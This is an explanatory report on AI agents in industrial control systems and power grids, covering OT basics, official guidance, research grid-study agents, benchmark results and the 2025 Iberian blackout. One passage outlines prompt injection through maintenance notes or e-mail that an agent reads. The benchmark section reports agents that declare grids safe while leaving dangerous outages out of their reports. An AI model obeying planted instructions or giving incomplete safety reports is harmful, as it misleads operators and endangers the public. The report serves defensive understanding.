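# AI agents in critical infrastructure: physical consequences, state attackers, and the rules on resilience and incident reporting

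## What is operational technology, and where do AI agents fit into it?

Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the computers that open valves in a waterworks, trip breakers in a substation or set the speed of a motor on an assembly line. Information technology (IT), by contrast, is office and business computing, which handles data and doesn't drive machinery. Engineers call the OT that runs an industrial process, from the sensors up to the operators' screens, an industrial control system (ICS). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also counts building automation, transport systems and doors that open to a badge as OT.

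Plant operators are starting to use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor and run this equipment, and attackers use AI to break into it. Much of the concern is about AI agents, meaning software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. Where an agent could be installed in a plant, and what it could physically control, depends on how the plant already works.

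### One pump, from sensor to control room

In a town's water system, a pump might fill a tank on a hill. A sensor at the foot of the tank measures the pressure of the water above, which gives the depth. A cable carries the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in the pump house. The PLC works in scans, usually many times a second. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs its stored logic and sets its outputs. The logic for a tank can be very short. It might start the pump when the water is below three metres and stop it when the water is above five. Between those levels, it leaves the pump as it is, because a motor that starts and stops every few seconds soon wears out.

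The PLC sends its output to an actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Here the actuator is the heavy switch that feeds current to the pump's motor; elsewhere it might be a valve or a breaker. The pump runs, the water rises, the sensor measures the new depth, and the PLC reads that measurement on its next scan. This cycle is a control loop, and it is closed-loop because measurements determine the commands without a person approving each one. Stouffer and colleagues list two alternatives: open loop, where fixed settings determine the output (such as a pump on a timer), and manual mode, where people control everything. Loops can be nested, with the result of one becoming the target of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

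The depths at which the pump starts and stops are set points. People change them through a human-machine interface, the operator's screen, which also shows the present depth, the state of the pump and the history of both. A water company with forty tanks does not post an operator at each one. It uses supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), software with which operators watch and command equipment spread over many sites. A server in the control room polls the pump houses over radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite, perhaps every 5 seconds or every 60. It stores the readings, raises alarms and sends out new set points. Between polls the PLC carries on with its own loop. (A refinery or power station, where everything stands on one site, more often has a distributed control system, which does a similar job over a local network.)

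So the person in the control room acts on a number that a sensor produced and several computers passed along, without ever seeing the water.

Suppose the sensor sticks at four metres while the pump is running. The PLC keeps the pump on and the tank overflows. In a process that could kill people, engineers add a safety instrumented system, a separate controller whose only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic and valve or switch. At the tank, this would mean a second probe near the rim that cuts the pump's power whatever the PLC commands. A real water tank would more likely have a simple float switch, and Stouffer and colleagues place full safety instrumented systems mainly in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. Traditional designs keep these systems physically separate from ordinary control. Some newer products let the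 two exchange information, which gives up part of that separation.

### The Purdue levels and the AI at each

Engineers sort all this equipment with the Purdue model, a layered map of a plant's networks that runs from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most useful official account of where AI fits on that map. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber agencies of six other countries. The table follows the guidance's scheme and adds the water company as an example.

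| Purdue level | Equipment | At the water company | AI uses, according to CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Depth sensor, pump switch | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | PLC in the pump house | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
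| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Control-room screens | Predictive models that catch early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (archives of past readings), production management systems | Archive of readings from every tank | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Planning, purchasing, billing | Language models and agents that improve work processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats and performance |

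Predictive machine learning is used at levels 0 to 3, where models learn from past readings how a healthy pump behaves and flag one that starts to deviate. Large language models (LLMs), the text-based kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the OT network. The split is largely because controllers have to respond on time and treat the same input the same way every time. CISA and its co-authors note that LLM engineers usually build in randomness, so the same input does not always produce the same output, and that AI systems may miss the strict timing OT requires.

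The scheme mixes established uses of AI with potential ones and gives no count of plants for either, so it shows where AI could be used but gives little evidence of how widely it is used now. The division between the upper and lower levels is also becoming less clear. Vendors now ship OT devices with AI built in, some of which may need an internet connection to work, and the agencies expect "intelligent devices" whose AI can engineer and modify control itself.

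The agencies define AI techniques broadly enough to include plain rule-based automation, so even the tank's start-stop rule would qualify, along with some safety instrumented systems. Water works have used this kind of automation for decades to switch pumps on and off. The agencies' advice concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and agents, where the safety and security questions are harder, and "AI" has that narrower meaning in what follows.

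### Why engineers do not run OT like an office network

Office security staff mostly protect information, so they put confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has tampered with the data), then availability (the system works when someone needs it). In OT, according to Stouffer and colleagues, safety comes first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality. A thief gains little by copying the tank's depth readings, but the town may run out of water if the control room can't get those readings for a day. Some OT data should still be kept secret. Network diagrams, logic diagrams and equipment inventories stay useful for years, and an attacker can use them to plan an attack.

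Because of this order, ordinary security measures can do damage. Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes sense on a laptop, but it is dangerous on a screen that an operator needs in an emergency. Rebooting a faulty machine, a common fix in an office, may stop production or disrupt a continuous process. Added security software can take up computing time that a controller needs. The NIST handbook's rule is that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

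The age of OT equipment makes it harder to secure. IT components last three to five years, while OT components typically last ten to fifteen and a whole system can stay in service for more than twenty. Many plants therefore run on operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes, and on hardware that may lack encryption, error logging or password protection and often lacks the spare memory to add them. Some PLCs have no anti-malware software available. When a fix is available, the vendor and the operator both have to test it, the operator may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. A plant that runs around the clock can therefore operate with a known flaw until its next planned shutdown.

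Isolation used to make up for much of this. Early OT ran proprietary protocols on special hardware and had little contact with the outside world. Companies have since connected it to their office networks for remote maintenance and business data, and standard networking has replaced much of the older technology. AI gives them another reason to connect it, since models need plant data and often run in the cloud. CISA and its partners are particularly concerned about new paths into the plant that are exposed to the internet.

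### What counts as critical infrastructure

A bakery's oven controller is OT, but a fault in it mostly affects the bakery. Governments reserve the term "critical infrastructure" for systems whose failure would hurt the wider public, though the United States and the European Union define the term differently.

A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. That wording remains law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, listed in CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. They include energy, water, dams, chemicals, nuclear, transport, health care and critical manufacturing, as well as financial services and commercial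 facilities. Stouffer and colleagues find OT in all sixteen, though more in some than in others.

Applying the definition to individual sites has proved hard. The federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when government inspectors found that it included petting zoos and water parks. By May 2021 a tighter list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top class, but CISA and other stakeholders told congressional auditors that the results were of little use to them. Partly for such reasons, policy has moved towards protecting functions, such as supplying power and clean water, as well as individual sites. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the main arrangements for confidential coordination with private owners and directed that states take over most risk management. A year later the Congressional Research Service described a replacement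 framework as still under consideration.

The European Union defines critical infrastructure by the service it supports. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, it is any asset, facility, equipment, network or system necessary for an essential service, meaning one crucial to vital societal functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. Each member state must identify the operators that provide such a service, are located and have their infrastructure in that country, and would cause significant disruption if an incident affected the service. Governments assess the disruption using factors such as the number of users, other sectors' dependence on the service and the availability of alternatives. The directive covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public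 administration, space and food. An ordinary chemical works therefore falls within an American sector but outside the European list, although member states may go further than the directive requires.

Most of an operator's duties under the directive start ten months after its government notifies it that it is a critical entity. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. The deadline for national legislation was October 2024, but most governments had yet to implement the directive in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. A separate law, the NIS 2 Directive, covers cybersecurity, and governments have to coordinate the two.

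### Advising, acting on approval, acting alone

Electricity is often cheaper at night, so the water company wants to do most of its pumping then, without letting any tank run low before breakfast. It gives the job to an AI agent that reads tariffs, weather forecasts and past demand.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent recommends higher set points for the night, and an operator who agrees enters them. In a second arrangement, the agent prepares the change and the software sends it once the operator presses a button to approve it. Engineers call this a human in the loop. In a third, the agent adjusts set points on its own through the night, and the operator reads the log in the morning. In all three cases the PLC still runs the pump, and the agent influences the flow of water through the set points that the PLC follows.

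The joint guidance draws a coarser line, between passive AI that makes recommendations and active AI that directly influences control. It identifies speed as the concern with active AI, since a problem can grow before any operator notices it. NSA (2025) lists keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions among the key measures in its summary.

How much safety human approval adds depends on the time available and on the person approving. A tank takes hours to fill, so an operator can think the proposal over. A relay that protects a power line has to open a breaker in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve. Stouffer and colleagues note that humans may be unable to meet the timing some processes demand, which is why automatic controllers exist. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators, and that people who rely on AI can lose the manual skills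 they need when it fails. An operator who has approved two hundred sensible proposals will probably not read the next one closely, and the agent is then in effect acting without review.

An agent can also affect a plant without changing set points. The guidance places autonomous defence of OT and IT systems at levels 4 and 5, well away from the pumps, but an agent doing this work can still affect the plant if it cuts a suspicious computer off the network and that computer is the operator's screen.

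### The operator's AI and the attacker's AI

AI agents in operational technology raise two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether AI that operators install will run equipment safely. Such an agent has legitimate access from its first day, and the danger is its errors. For example, a model may be out of date because the plant has changed, or an LLM may fluently state something false. Plant records and controlled tests can provide evidence about this. The second question is how much AI helps intruders. An intruder's agent starts with no access, so it has to find a way in and then work out what the equipment does. The evidence here comes from incident investigations and tests of attacking skill.

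The joint guidance is almost entirely about operators. It makes one forecast about attackers, that AI-enabled attacks on IT and OT will increase as more AI systems are deployed, but gives no data to support it.

An attacker can target the operator's own AI. Plant data that a company has gathered in one place to train a model can help an intruder plan a more precise attack on the process. An attacker can also plant instructions in the maintenance notes or e-mail that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. This technique is known as prompt injection. The attacker then doesn't need to break into the control network, because the agent already has access to it.

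## What do AI agents do in power grids and plants today?

AI agents for power grids mostly run studies on computer models of a grid, and researchers have built most of them. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, calls current work on language-model agents for power systems "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed", though he also says that production agents are beginning to appear. The guidance by CISA and its partners gives no count of agents in water works or factories, but grid operators, universities and a US national laboratory have published enough about electricity to show what agents do there and where they fail.

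### Forecasts, chatbots and pilots

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of that state. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists uses of machine learning in grid operation and planning, including more accurate forecasts. It describes control-room software that gives operators insights and recommendations when demand or generation changes quickly. The software only recommends, as in the most cautious arrangement at the water company.

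Language models have had a more clerical role. ISON (2024), a network of system operators, described tools for building chatbots that answer employees' questions about company policies, desk procedures and protocols. Work on automated decision support for operations had only reached the point of deciding what to research. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states, published lessons from its AI experiments that November and cautioned that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

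Some pilots have since brought generative AI closer to grid operations. In a December 2025 briefing to ERCOT's technology and security committee, *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems*, the Harvard engineer Le Xie pointed to two projects with grid operators (Xie, 2025). The software company OATI had launched a pilot of a generative AI platform for grid operations with CAISO, the Californian operator, and PJM was working with Google's Tapestry project on interconnection, the process of connecting new power stations to the network. Xie doesn't explain in the slides what either system may control. Interconnection, at least, is planning work, and because engineers can catch an error before anything is built, using AI there is a much smaller step than giving an agent authority to switch lines on a live grid.

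### Why operators are interested

CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on AI in grid operation. In 2024 the group finished a report on how AI could help operators cope with too much data, unfamiliar situations and a growing mental load. Renewable generation adds to all three because its output changes with the weather and much of it comes from many small sites.

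Demand is also rising. According to Xie, ERCOT was tracking 189 gigawatts of large new loads in late 2025, about 70% of it from data centres, compared with 56 gigawatts in September 2024. Many of these projects may never be built, but engineers still have to study whether the network could carry them. Utilities told Utility Dive that they were looking to AI to help keep supply reliable as loads grow.

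*X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) describes engineers doing those studies by hand across several specialised programs and datasets, which is slow and requires deep expertise. An agent that only ran the studies faster would be useful to a grid operator and would need no access to live equipment, which probably explains why so many published agents are study assistants.

### How an agent carries out a grid study

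A study starts from a model of the grid. The model consists of buses, which are the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect, and of the lines between them, each with a limit on how much power it can carry before it overheats. Engineers use a program known as a power-flow solver to work out the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. At each bus *i*, the active power (the part that does useful work) has to satisfy this equation:

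$$P_i = V_i \sum_j V_j \left[ G_{ij}\cos(\delta_i-\delta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\delta_i-\delta_j) \right]$$

Here *V* is the size of the voltage, δ is its phase angle (how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the others), and *G* and *B* are electrical properties of the network between the buses. A similar equation covers reactive power, which affects voltage. Each bus's voltage appears in its neighbours' equations, so the solver has to solve all the equations at once.

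A language model predicts likely next words, so it can produce a plausible list of voltages that no real grid could have. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, point out that the model writes wrong numbers in the same confident format as right ones, so an operator can't tell them apart without running the solver again. They propose that the language model interpret the request, choose tools and explain the results, while a trusted solver does all the calculation. A separate check would then compare the output with physical and operating limits before any number reaches the operator. If the check failed, the system would retry a limited number of times or report that it has no answer.

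X-GridAgent, which Wen and Chen built at Texas A&M University, shows how the language model and the solver work together. In their example, an engineer asks in ordinary English for the three most heavily loaded lines in a standard 118-bus test grid, and asks whether losing any of them would cause trouble. A planning layer turns the request into three tasks:

1. Run a power-flow calculation on the whole grid.
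2. Pick out the three lines that are closest to their limits.
3. Remove each of those lines in turn, recalculate, and report any limit that the remaining grid exceeds.

The third task is contingency analysis. A contingency is the loss of a piece of equipment, and engineers call the analysis "N-1" when they remove one piece at a time.

A coordination layer runs the tasks in order and stores the results, so that the third task can use the lines the second one found. An action layer then picks a function for each task from eight sets of tools, most of which run calculations in the open-source program pandapower. One set can change loads or remove lines, but only in the model of the grid, and it has no connection to real switches. After each calculation, the language model checks whether the task is complete and, if not, chooses another tool. This check is weaker than the separate one that Rojas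 and colleagues ask for, because the same kind of model that might misread a result also decides whether the result is good enough.

PowerAgent, the project that Xie presented to ERCOT, is a set of workflows, tool connections and adapted AI models meant to work with simulation software that engineers already trust. In one demonstration, agents study the effect of connecting a data centre. They check for overloaded lines and voltage problems, repeat the check with equipment out of service, and suggest remedies. A person can step in during the workflow. Xie compares the agent to a co-pilot, with engineers still in control. He says obstacles to deployment include such agents' tendency to make mistakes when they perform complex tasks from end to end, and their vulnerability to manipulation.

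Similar systems exist for the local networks that deliver power to homes. Badmus's *PowerChain to PowerDAG* describes two agents that build multi-step studies from utility data. The second agent also uses examples from expert engineers and has a supervisor that detects invalid actions before the software runs them.

### From studies to proposed actions

Grid-Agent goes further, since it looks for a way to fix a grid that is already in trouble. Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, gave it simulated networks with overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits or buses cut off from supply. It divides the work among five software agents:

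1. The topology agent reads the state of the network and lists the violations.
2. The planner, which is the language model, writes a list of actions. Its instructions tell it to try switching lines first, then batteries, and to cut customers' supply only as a last resort.
3. The executor applies those actions to a copy of the network, after checking that they won't make the calculation fail.
4. The validator runs the power flow again and looks for old violations that remain and new ones that the plan has caused. If the plan hasn't helped, the validator restores the earlier copy and asks for another plan.
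5. The summariser writes an explanation and saves the case as training material.

With four of the six language models the team tried, Grid-Agent solved every scenario, including one with 29 simultaneous violations. Of the two smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 63% and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. GPT-4.1 nano rarely cut customers' supply, which some scenarios require, and the team suspects this explains some of its failures. The fastest model that solved every scenario took under six seconds on average.

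These results don't show that Grid-Agent could run a control room. The system is allowed to place a battery at any bus it chooses, and most of the models used this option heavily. A real operator can use the batteries already connected but can't install one somewhere new in six seconds. The experiments also compare language models only with one another. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with conventional optimisation software, which solves the same kind of problem mathematically, to future work. They call the system an exploration and say that it is not ready for production.

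Other developers' figures vary widely with the task. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory, reports correct solutions with every language model tested, including the smaller ones. Its agents handle optimal power flow (finding the cheapest way to run the generators within the grid's limits) and N-1 analysis, and in both cases the solver does the difficult calculations. Rojas and colleagues asked one of their agents to fix the violations that follow an outage. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases, though it cut total violations by about half. Small models seem to do well at calling the right solver but less well at deciding what to change.

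### Finding the most dangerous outages

Developers who test their own agents can choose tasks that suit them, so shared benchmarks are more informative. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the worst double outages in a standard 39-bus grid. The grid has 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could run an exact calculation on only 80 pairs and then had to submit the 20 it considered most severe.

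The agents had two quick ranking tools for choosing which pairs to check. One ranked pairs by how much power their lines were already carrying, from most to least. The other estimated how power would shift onto the remaining lines after the outage. The team ran simple scripts under the same limits and repeated the test on eight versions of the grid.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst outages reported | Severity of the worst outage found, compared with the true worst |
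|---|---|---|
| Script: most heavily loaded lines first | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Script: mixture of three rankings | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the language models, but its results varied a lot between versions of the grid. On average, it found far fewer of the dangerous outages than a script that used one of the tools GPT-5.5 had. If it had worked down the list of heavily loaded lines, it would have found about ten of the worst twenty outages instead of six. Even random choice came within 7% of the worst case, so the figures in the last column are less impressive than they look.

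The other models failed in more ordinary ways. Qwen3.5 worked down the less useful of the two rankings and did no better than chance. Mistral-Nemo stopped after checking an average of 28 pairs, although it could have checked 80. Command-R found 13% of the worst outages but submitted a report in only one run out of eight, so it got credit for very little of what it found.

The agents could also adjust generator output to make the worst outages less severe. None of the language models tried this, but one of the scripts did, and it reduced the overloads by about 8%. The task didn't require this step, so the result is better evidence of what the models do unprompted than of whether they could have done it.

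Mylonas and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that declares a grid safe when it isn't, so they count every dangerous outage that the agent leaves out of its report or includes without having checked it. An operator who receives a tidy report on twenty outages has no reason to suspect that fourteen worse ones are missing. The test is limited by a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, and the team does not offer it as a final ranking of models.

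### Following a procedure

GPT-5.5 did much better in a test that laid out the procedure in advance. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on dynamic studies, which simulate the seconds after a disturbance. In the first task, the computer model of a solar plant failed all eight of its quality tests because its controls reacted too strongly. An agent had five attempts to fix the model and could change four numbers in it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 fixed it in all ten of their runs, usually at the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 fixed it in nine.

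In the second task, the agents received a list of ten short circuits. They had to estimate which were most dangerous, simulate the worst three and test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in every run, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in 90% and Haiku 4.5 in 70%. A much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, never succeeded. Haiku and Qwen usually failed because they couldn't operate the simulation program, and rarely because they misjudged the faults. The agents' first estimates were sometimes too optimistic. For one fault, all five of the larger models expected the lowest voltage to be between 68% and 72% of normal, but the true figure was 66%. They got the correct figure when they ran the simulation, as the procedure required.

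GPT-5.5 succeeded every time in Zhang and colleagues' test but found under a third of the worst outages in the other benchmark. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in several ways. But Zhang and colleagues gave their agents seven written steps and ten candidates, while the agents in the outage search had to work out their own way to search 1,035. Stronger models released since these tests may search better. On this evidence, a utility could more safely give an agent a routine with a known sequence than ask it an open question about what might go wrong.

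### Small problems, small models

Trashchenkov's benchmark covers a wider range of engineering, with 41 types of problem, including fault currents, protective relays, battery schedules and restoring supply. A program recalculates each answer and ignores the agent's explanation, because a well-written explanation can accompany a plan that overloads a generator. The strongest agents came close to the maximum score. Using GPT-5.5, OpenAI's command-line agent Codex gave a workable answer to 40 of the 41 published problems and to all 41 newly generated ones.

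These exercises are small, though, with networks of a few buses and no professional software to operate. All three main agents that Trashchenkov tested still failed one battery-scheduling problem in the same way. On another problem, all three located a fault correctly, but the benchmark marked them wrong because its checking program contained an error. Utilities that plan to check an agent's work automatically face the same risk.

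Cheaper and smaller models made errors that would alarm an engineer. One reported a fault current a thousand times too small, and others scheduled a battery beyond its charge limits or wrongly judged whether equipment would stay connected through a disturbance. Average scores for four such models ranged from 0.44 to 0.93 out of 1. The software managing a model's tools also made a large difference to scores. GLM-4.6, an open model, scored 0.78 with one program and 0.44 with another, although Trashchenkov ran each combination only once.

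This is a problem for utilities, which may be unable to send confidential grid data to an outside company. For such cases, Rojas and colleagues recommend models that can run on a utility's own computers. Trashchenkov notes that cost and data rules often lead engineers to choose smaller models. A utility that follows its own confidentiality rules may therefore end up with the models that make the most mistakes.

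Giving an agent more data doesn't necessarily help. In tests with *PowerBench* (2026), leading models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled to analyse several together. In many of the failures, the agent had already retrieved the evidence it needed. The test data were synthetic and generated with help from language models, so real plant records might be harder or easier to work with.

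It is also unclear whether these agents would work on full-size grids. The largest network in the Grid-Agent experiments had 69 buses, while real transmission networks can have thousands. Zhang and colleagues expect that a network of that size would be too much for Grid-Agent's single planner, and they suggest giving each region its own agent that reports to a central coordinator. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) presents AgentiGrid, a research platform in which a language model proposes changes to a grid plan and powerful solvers test them. All of its preliminary experiments used a 200-bus case.

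## Why can a wrong command do more harm than stolen data?

When one of Grid-Agent's plans made a simulated network worse, the software restored a saved copy and tried again. An operator who sends a bad plan to a real substation can cancel the command, but that won't repair a transformer that has already burned out.

A wrong command can do more harm than stolen data because it changes the physical process, and the damage can reach people and machines far from the computer that received it. Copying a file leaves the original in place and the equipment running. Data theft can still hurt people badly, for example when a thief uses hospital records to blackmail patients.

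### Why physical damage is hard to undo

Many plants contain something dangerous, such as steam under pressure, water behind a dam or a tank of chlorine. The energy or the poison is already there, so a wrong command only has to release it. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while an instrument showed the level falling. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. No attacker was involved. One of the faults was much like the stuck sensor on the water company's tank, but the tower held flammable liquid instead of water.

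Switching everything off doesn't always prevent harm. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor stops, so the cooling has to keep working. When the Spanish grid failed in April 2025, four running reactors shut down safely and emergency generators took over their cooling (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025, *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*). But Spain's main business lobby reported damage to industrial ovens and said that refineries might need a week or more to resume full operation (Insurance Journal, 2025).

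A wrong command can cause physical harm that restoring a backup can't undo, such as a bent turbine shaft or unsafe water that has already reached people's taps. A plant can restore a PLC's program and set points from backup, just as an office can restore lost files. It should keep those copies, because repaired machinery is useless without them.

Replacing damaged machinery can take far longer than removing the intruder. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, often for one site, and each can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Delivery commonly takes more than a year. Large turbines also take months or years to replace, and a utility can't afford to keep a spare of everything.

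Losing small devices can also cause long delays. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, by Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), points out that many plants use controllers so old that nobody makes them any more. A plant usually keeps a few spares for ordinary failures. If an attack permanently disabled most of its controllers of one type, engineers would have to choose a modern replacement, program it, test it and put it into service. Ginter and colleagues expect the plant would be down for weeks or months. They infer this from how plants keep spares, but the estimate is plausible because OT systems can stay in service for more than twenty years.

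Failures also spread. When a power line disconnects, its load shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload. Engineers run contingency studies for this reason, and they have begun to hand these studies to AI agents. A blackout also stops water pumps and mobile phone masts, and the crews restoring power need phones and fuel.

The people hurt by a wrong command often have no connection with the computer system. A family living below a dam has never used the software that runs the gates and may not know it exists. They can't protect themselves by changing a password or switching to an operator with better security.

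### A grid can leave its operators about a second

All the large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. In North America, they keep the grid at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The frequency stays steady as long as generation matches demand. If a big power station suddenly disconnects, customers go on drawing the same power, and the remaining generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation. That slows them down, and the frequency falls. This formula gives the speed of the fall in the first moments:

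$$\text{Rate of frequency change} = \frac{f_0 \times \Delta P}{2 \times H \times S}$$

- *f*₀ is the normal frequency, here 60 Hz.
- Δ*P* is the power that the grid has suddenly lost, in megawatts.
- *S* is the total capacity of the generators on the grid, in the same units.
- *H* is the inertia constant, in seconds. It measures how long the generators could supply their full output from the energy of their spinning parts alone.

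*H* times *S* is therefore the energy stored in the rotation, and Δ*P* is how fast the grid is using it up. The 2 is there because a spinning object's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so losing 1% of the energy lowers the speed by only about half a per cent.

Suppose *H* is 4 seconds and the grid loses 5% of its capacity. The frequency then falls by 60 × 0.05 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.375 Hz every second. If automatic relays start cutting off customers, which engineers call load shedding, at an illustrative threshold of 59.5 Hz, the frequency falls from 60 Hz to that threshold in about 1.3 seconds.

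Power stations would barely have begun to react. Linnert and colleagues note that European rules require generators to begin their first automatic response within 2 seconds and allow up to 30 seconds to deliver all of it. Solar panels and most wind turbines connect through electronics and add little inertia, so the frequency would reach the threshold sooner on a grid that has more of them and less spinning machinery. If *H* were 2 seconds, it would take about 0.7 seconds.

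For simplicity, the calculation assumes that nothing responds as the frequency falls. In practice, motors draw a little less power as they slow, and some batteries react within a fraction of a second. Losing 5% of generation at once would also be extraordinary on a continental grid, though on a small island the loss of one power station might be enough to cause it.

Even so, nobody can read an alarm, understand it and press a button in 1.3 seconds. Language models would struggle too, since those in the Grid-Agent experiments took seconds to produce a plan. Engineers therefore decide beforehand which customers the relays will disconnect and at what grid frequency, and the relays then act automatically.

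An AI agent that needs approval can still be useful on such a grid, but an operator has to give that approval before the command goes out. If the operator approves a switching plan that mistakenly disconnects a power station, that approval is the last human decision before some customers lose power. An AI system acting within a second would have to do so without approval, so the utility would need to establish in advance that it behaves safely, as it does with a relay.

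### A waterworks can leave them hours

Water treatment is usually much slower. Imagine that an agent at the water company wrongly stops the pump that adds disinfectant. Treated water passes through a tank that holds 4,000 cubic metres, at 500 cubic metres an hour, and mixes thoroughly on the way. It would take eight hours for that much water to flow through. The share of disinfectant left after *t* hours is then:

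$$e^{-t/8}$$

After one hour, 88% of the disinfectant remains. It takes about five and a half hours to fall by half, roughly 15,000 times as long as the frequency took to reach its threshold. Disinfectant also breaks down by itself, so a real tank would lose it somewhat faster. An operator would have time to notice the falling readings, send somebody to take a sample and restart the pump by hand. The delay from asking a person to approve every change to the dose would do almost no harm.

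The extra hours help only if somebody knows that something is wrong. If the sensor is faulty or an intruder has falsified its readings, the screen may look normal all afternoon while weakly treated water flows into the town. A slow process can also have fast parts. For instance, closing a large valve too quickly sends a pressure wave through the pipes that can burst them within seconds. One approval rule for a whole waterworks therefore makes little sense, because the right rule depends on how quickly each command takes effect and how soon people would notice a mistake.

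### How Spain and Portugal lost power

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal suffered a total blackout. The Government of Spain (2025) reported seven weeks later that more than 75 investigators in six teams had examined the grid operator, regional control centres and power stations and found no evidence of a cyberattack. They did find security weaknesses that might expose the system in future.

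The most authoritative account of the cause is the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. Engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were not involved, led the panel of 49 experts. The report describes the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The frequency formula above therefore doesn't explain how this blackout began, but the grid also collapsed very quickly.

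The previous evening, one of ten power stations scheduled to help control voltage announced that it would be unavailable, and the grid operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. Just after noon, power began to swing across the network. Operators calmed the swings using an agreed procedure, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. The grid operator called up another power station in the south to lower the voltage, but according to the Government of Spain, that station needed an hour and a half to start.

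The rest took about a minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32 | Voltage in Spain begins a rapid, steady rise |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
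| 12:33:24 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:30 | The system has collapsed |

The first loss, in Granada, was about 1.4% of Spain's demand, which Linnert and colleagues put at roughly 25,000 megawatts. It was dangerous because it raised the voltage. Power stations disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Many of them had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each station that disconnected pushed it up a little more for those that remained, until they disconnected too.

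ENTSO-E found no single root cause of the blackout. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage had less room to rise before stations disconnected. Many wind and solar plants couldn't adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed, and some conventional stations didn't adjust theirs as much as the rules required. Many protective devices had settings that didn't meet the requirements or didn't suit the grid. The Spanish inquiry also concluded that some of the disconnections appeared improper.

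The grid also had shunt reactors that could have helped. These are large coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. Operators in Spain switched them by hand and had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. A simple automatic rule, without AI, might have been fast enough, but so many other things had gone wrong that it is hard to say whether it would have kept the grid running.

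Automatic load shedding worked but didn't help, because it is designed for a shortage of power, which lowers the frequency. Cutting off customers when the voltage is too high leaves the lines even more lightly loaded, which if anything raises the voltage further. An AI agent that had learned to treat every emergency as a power shortage could make the same mistake.

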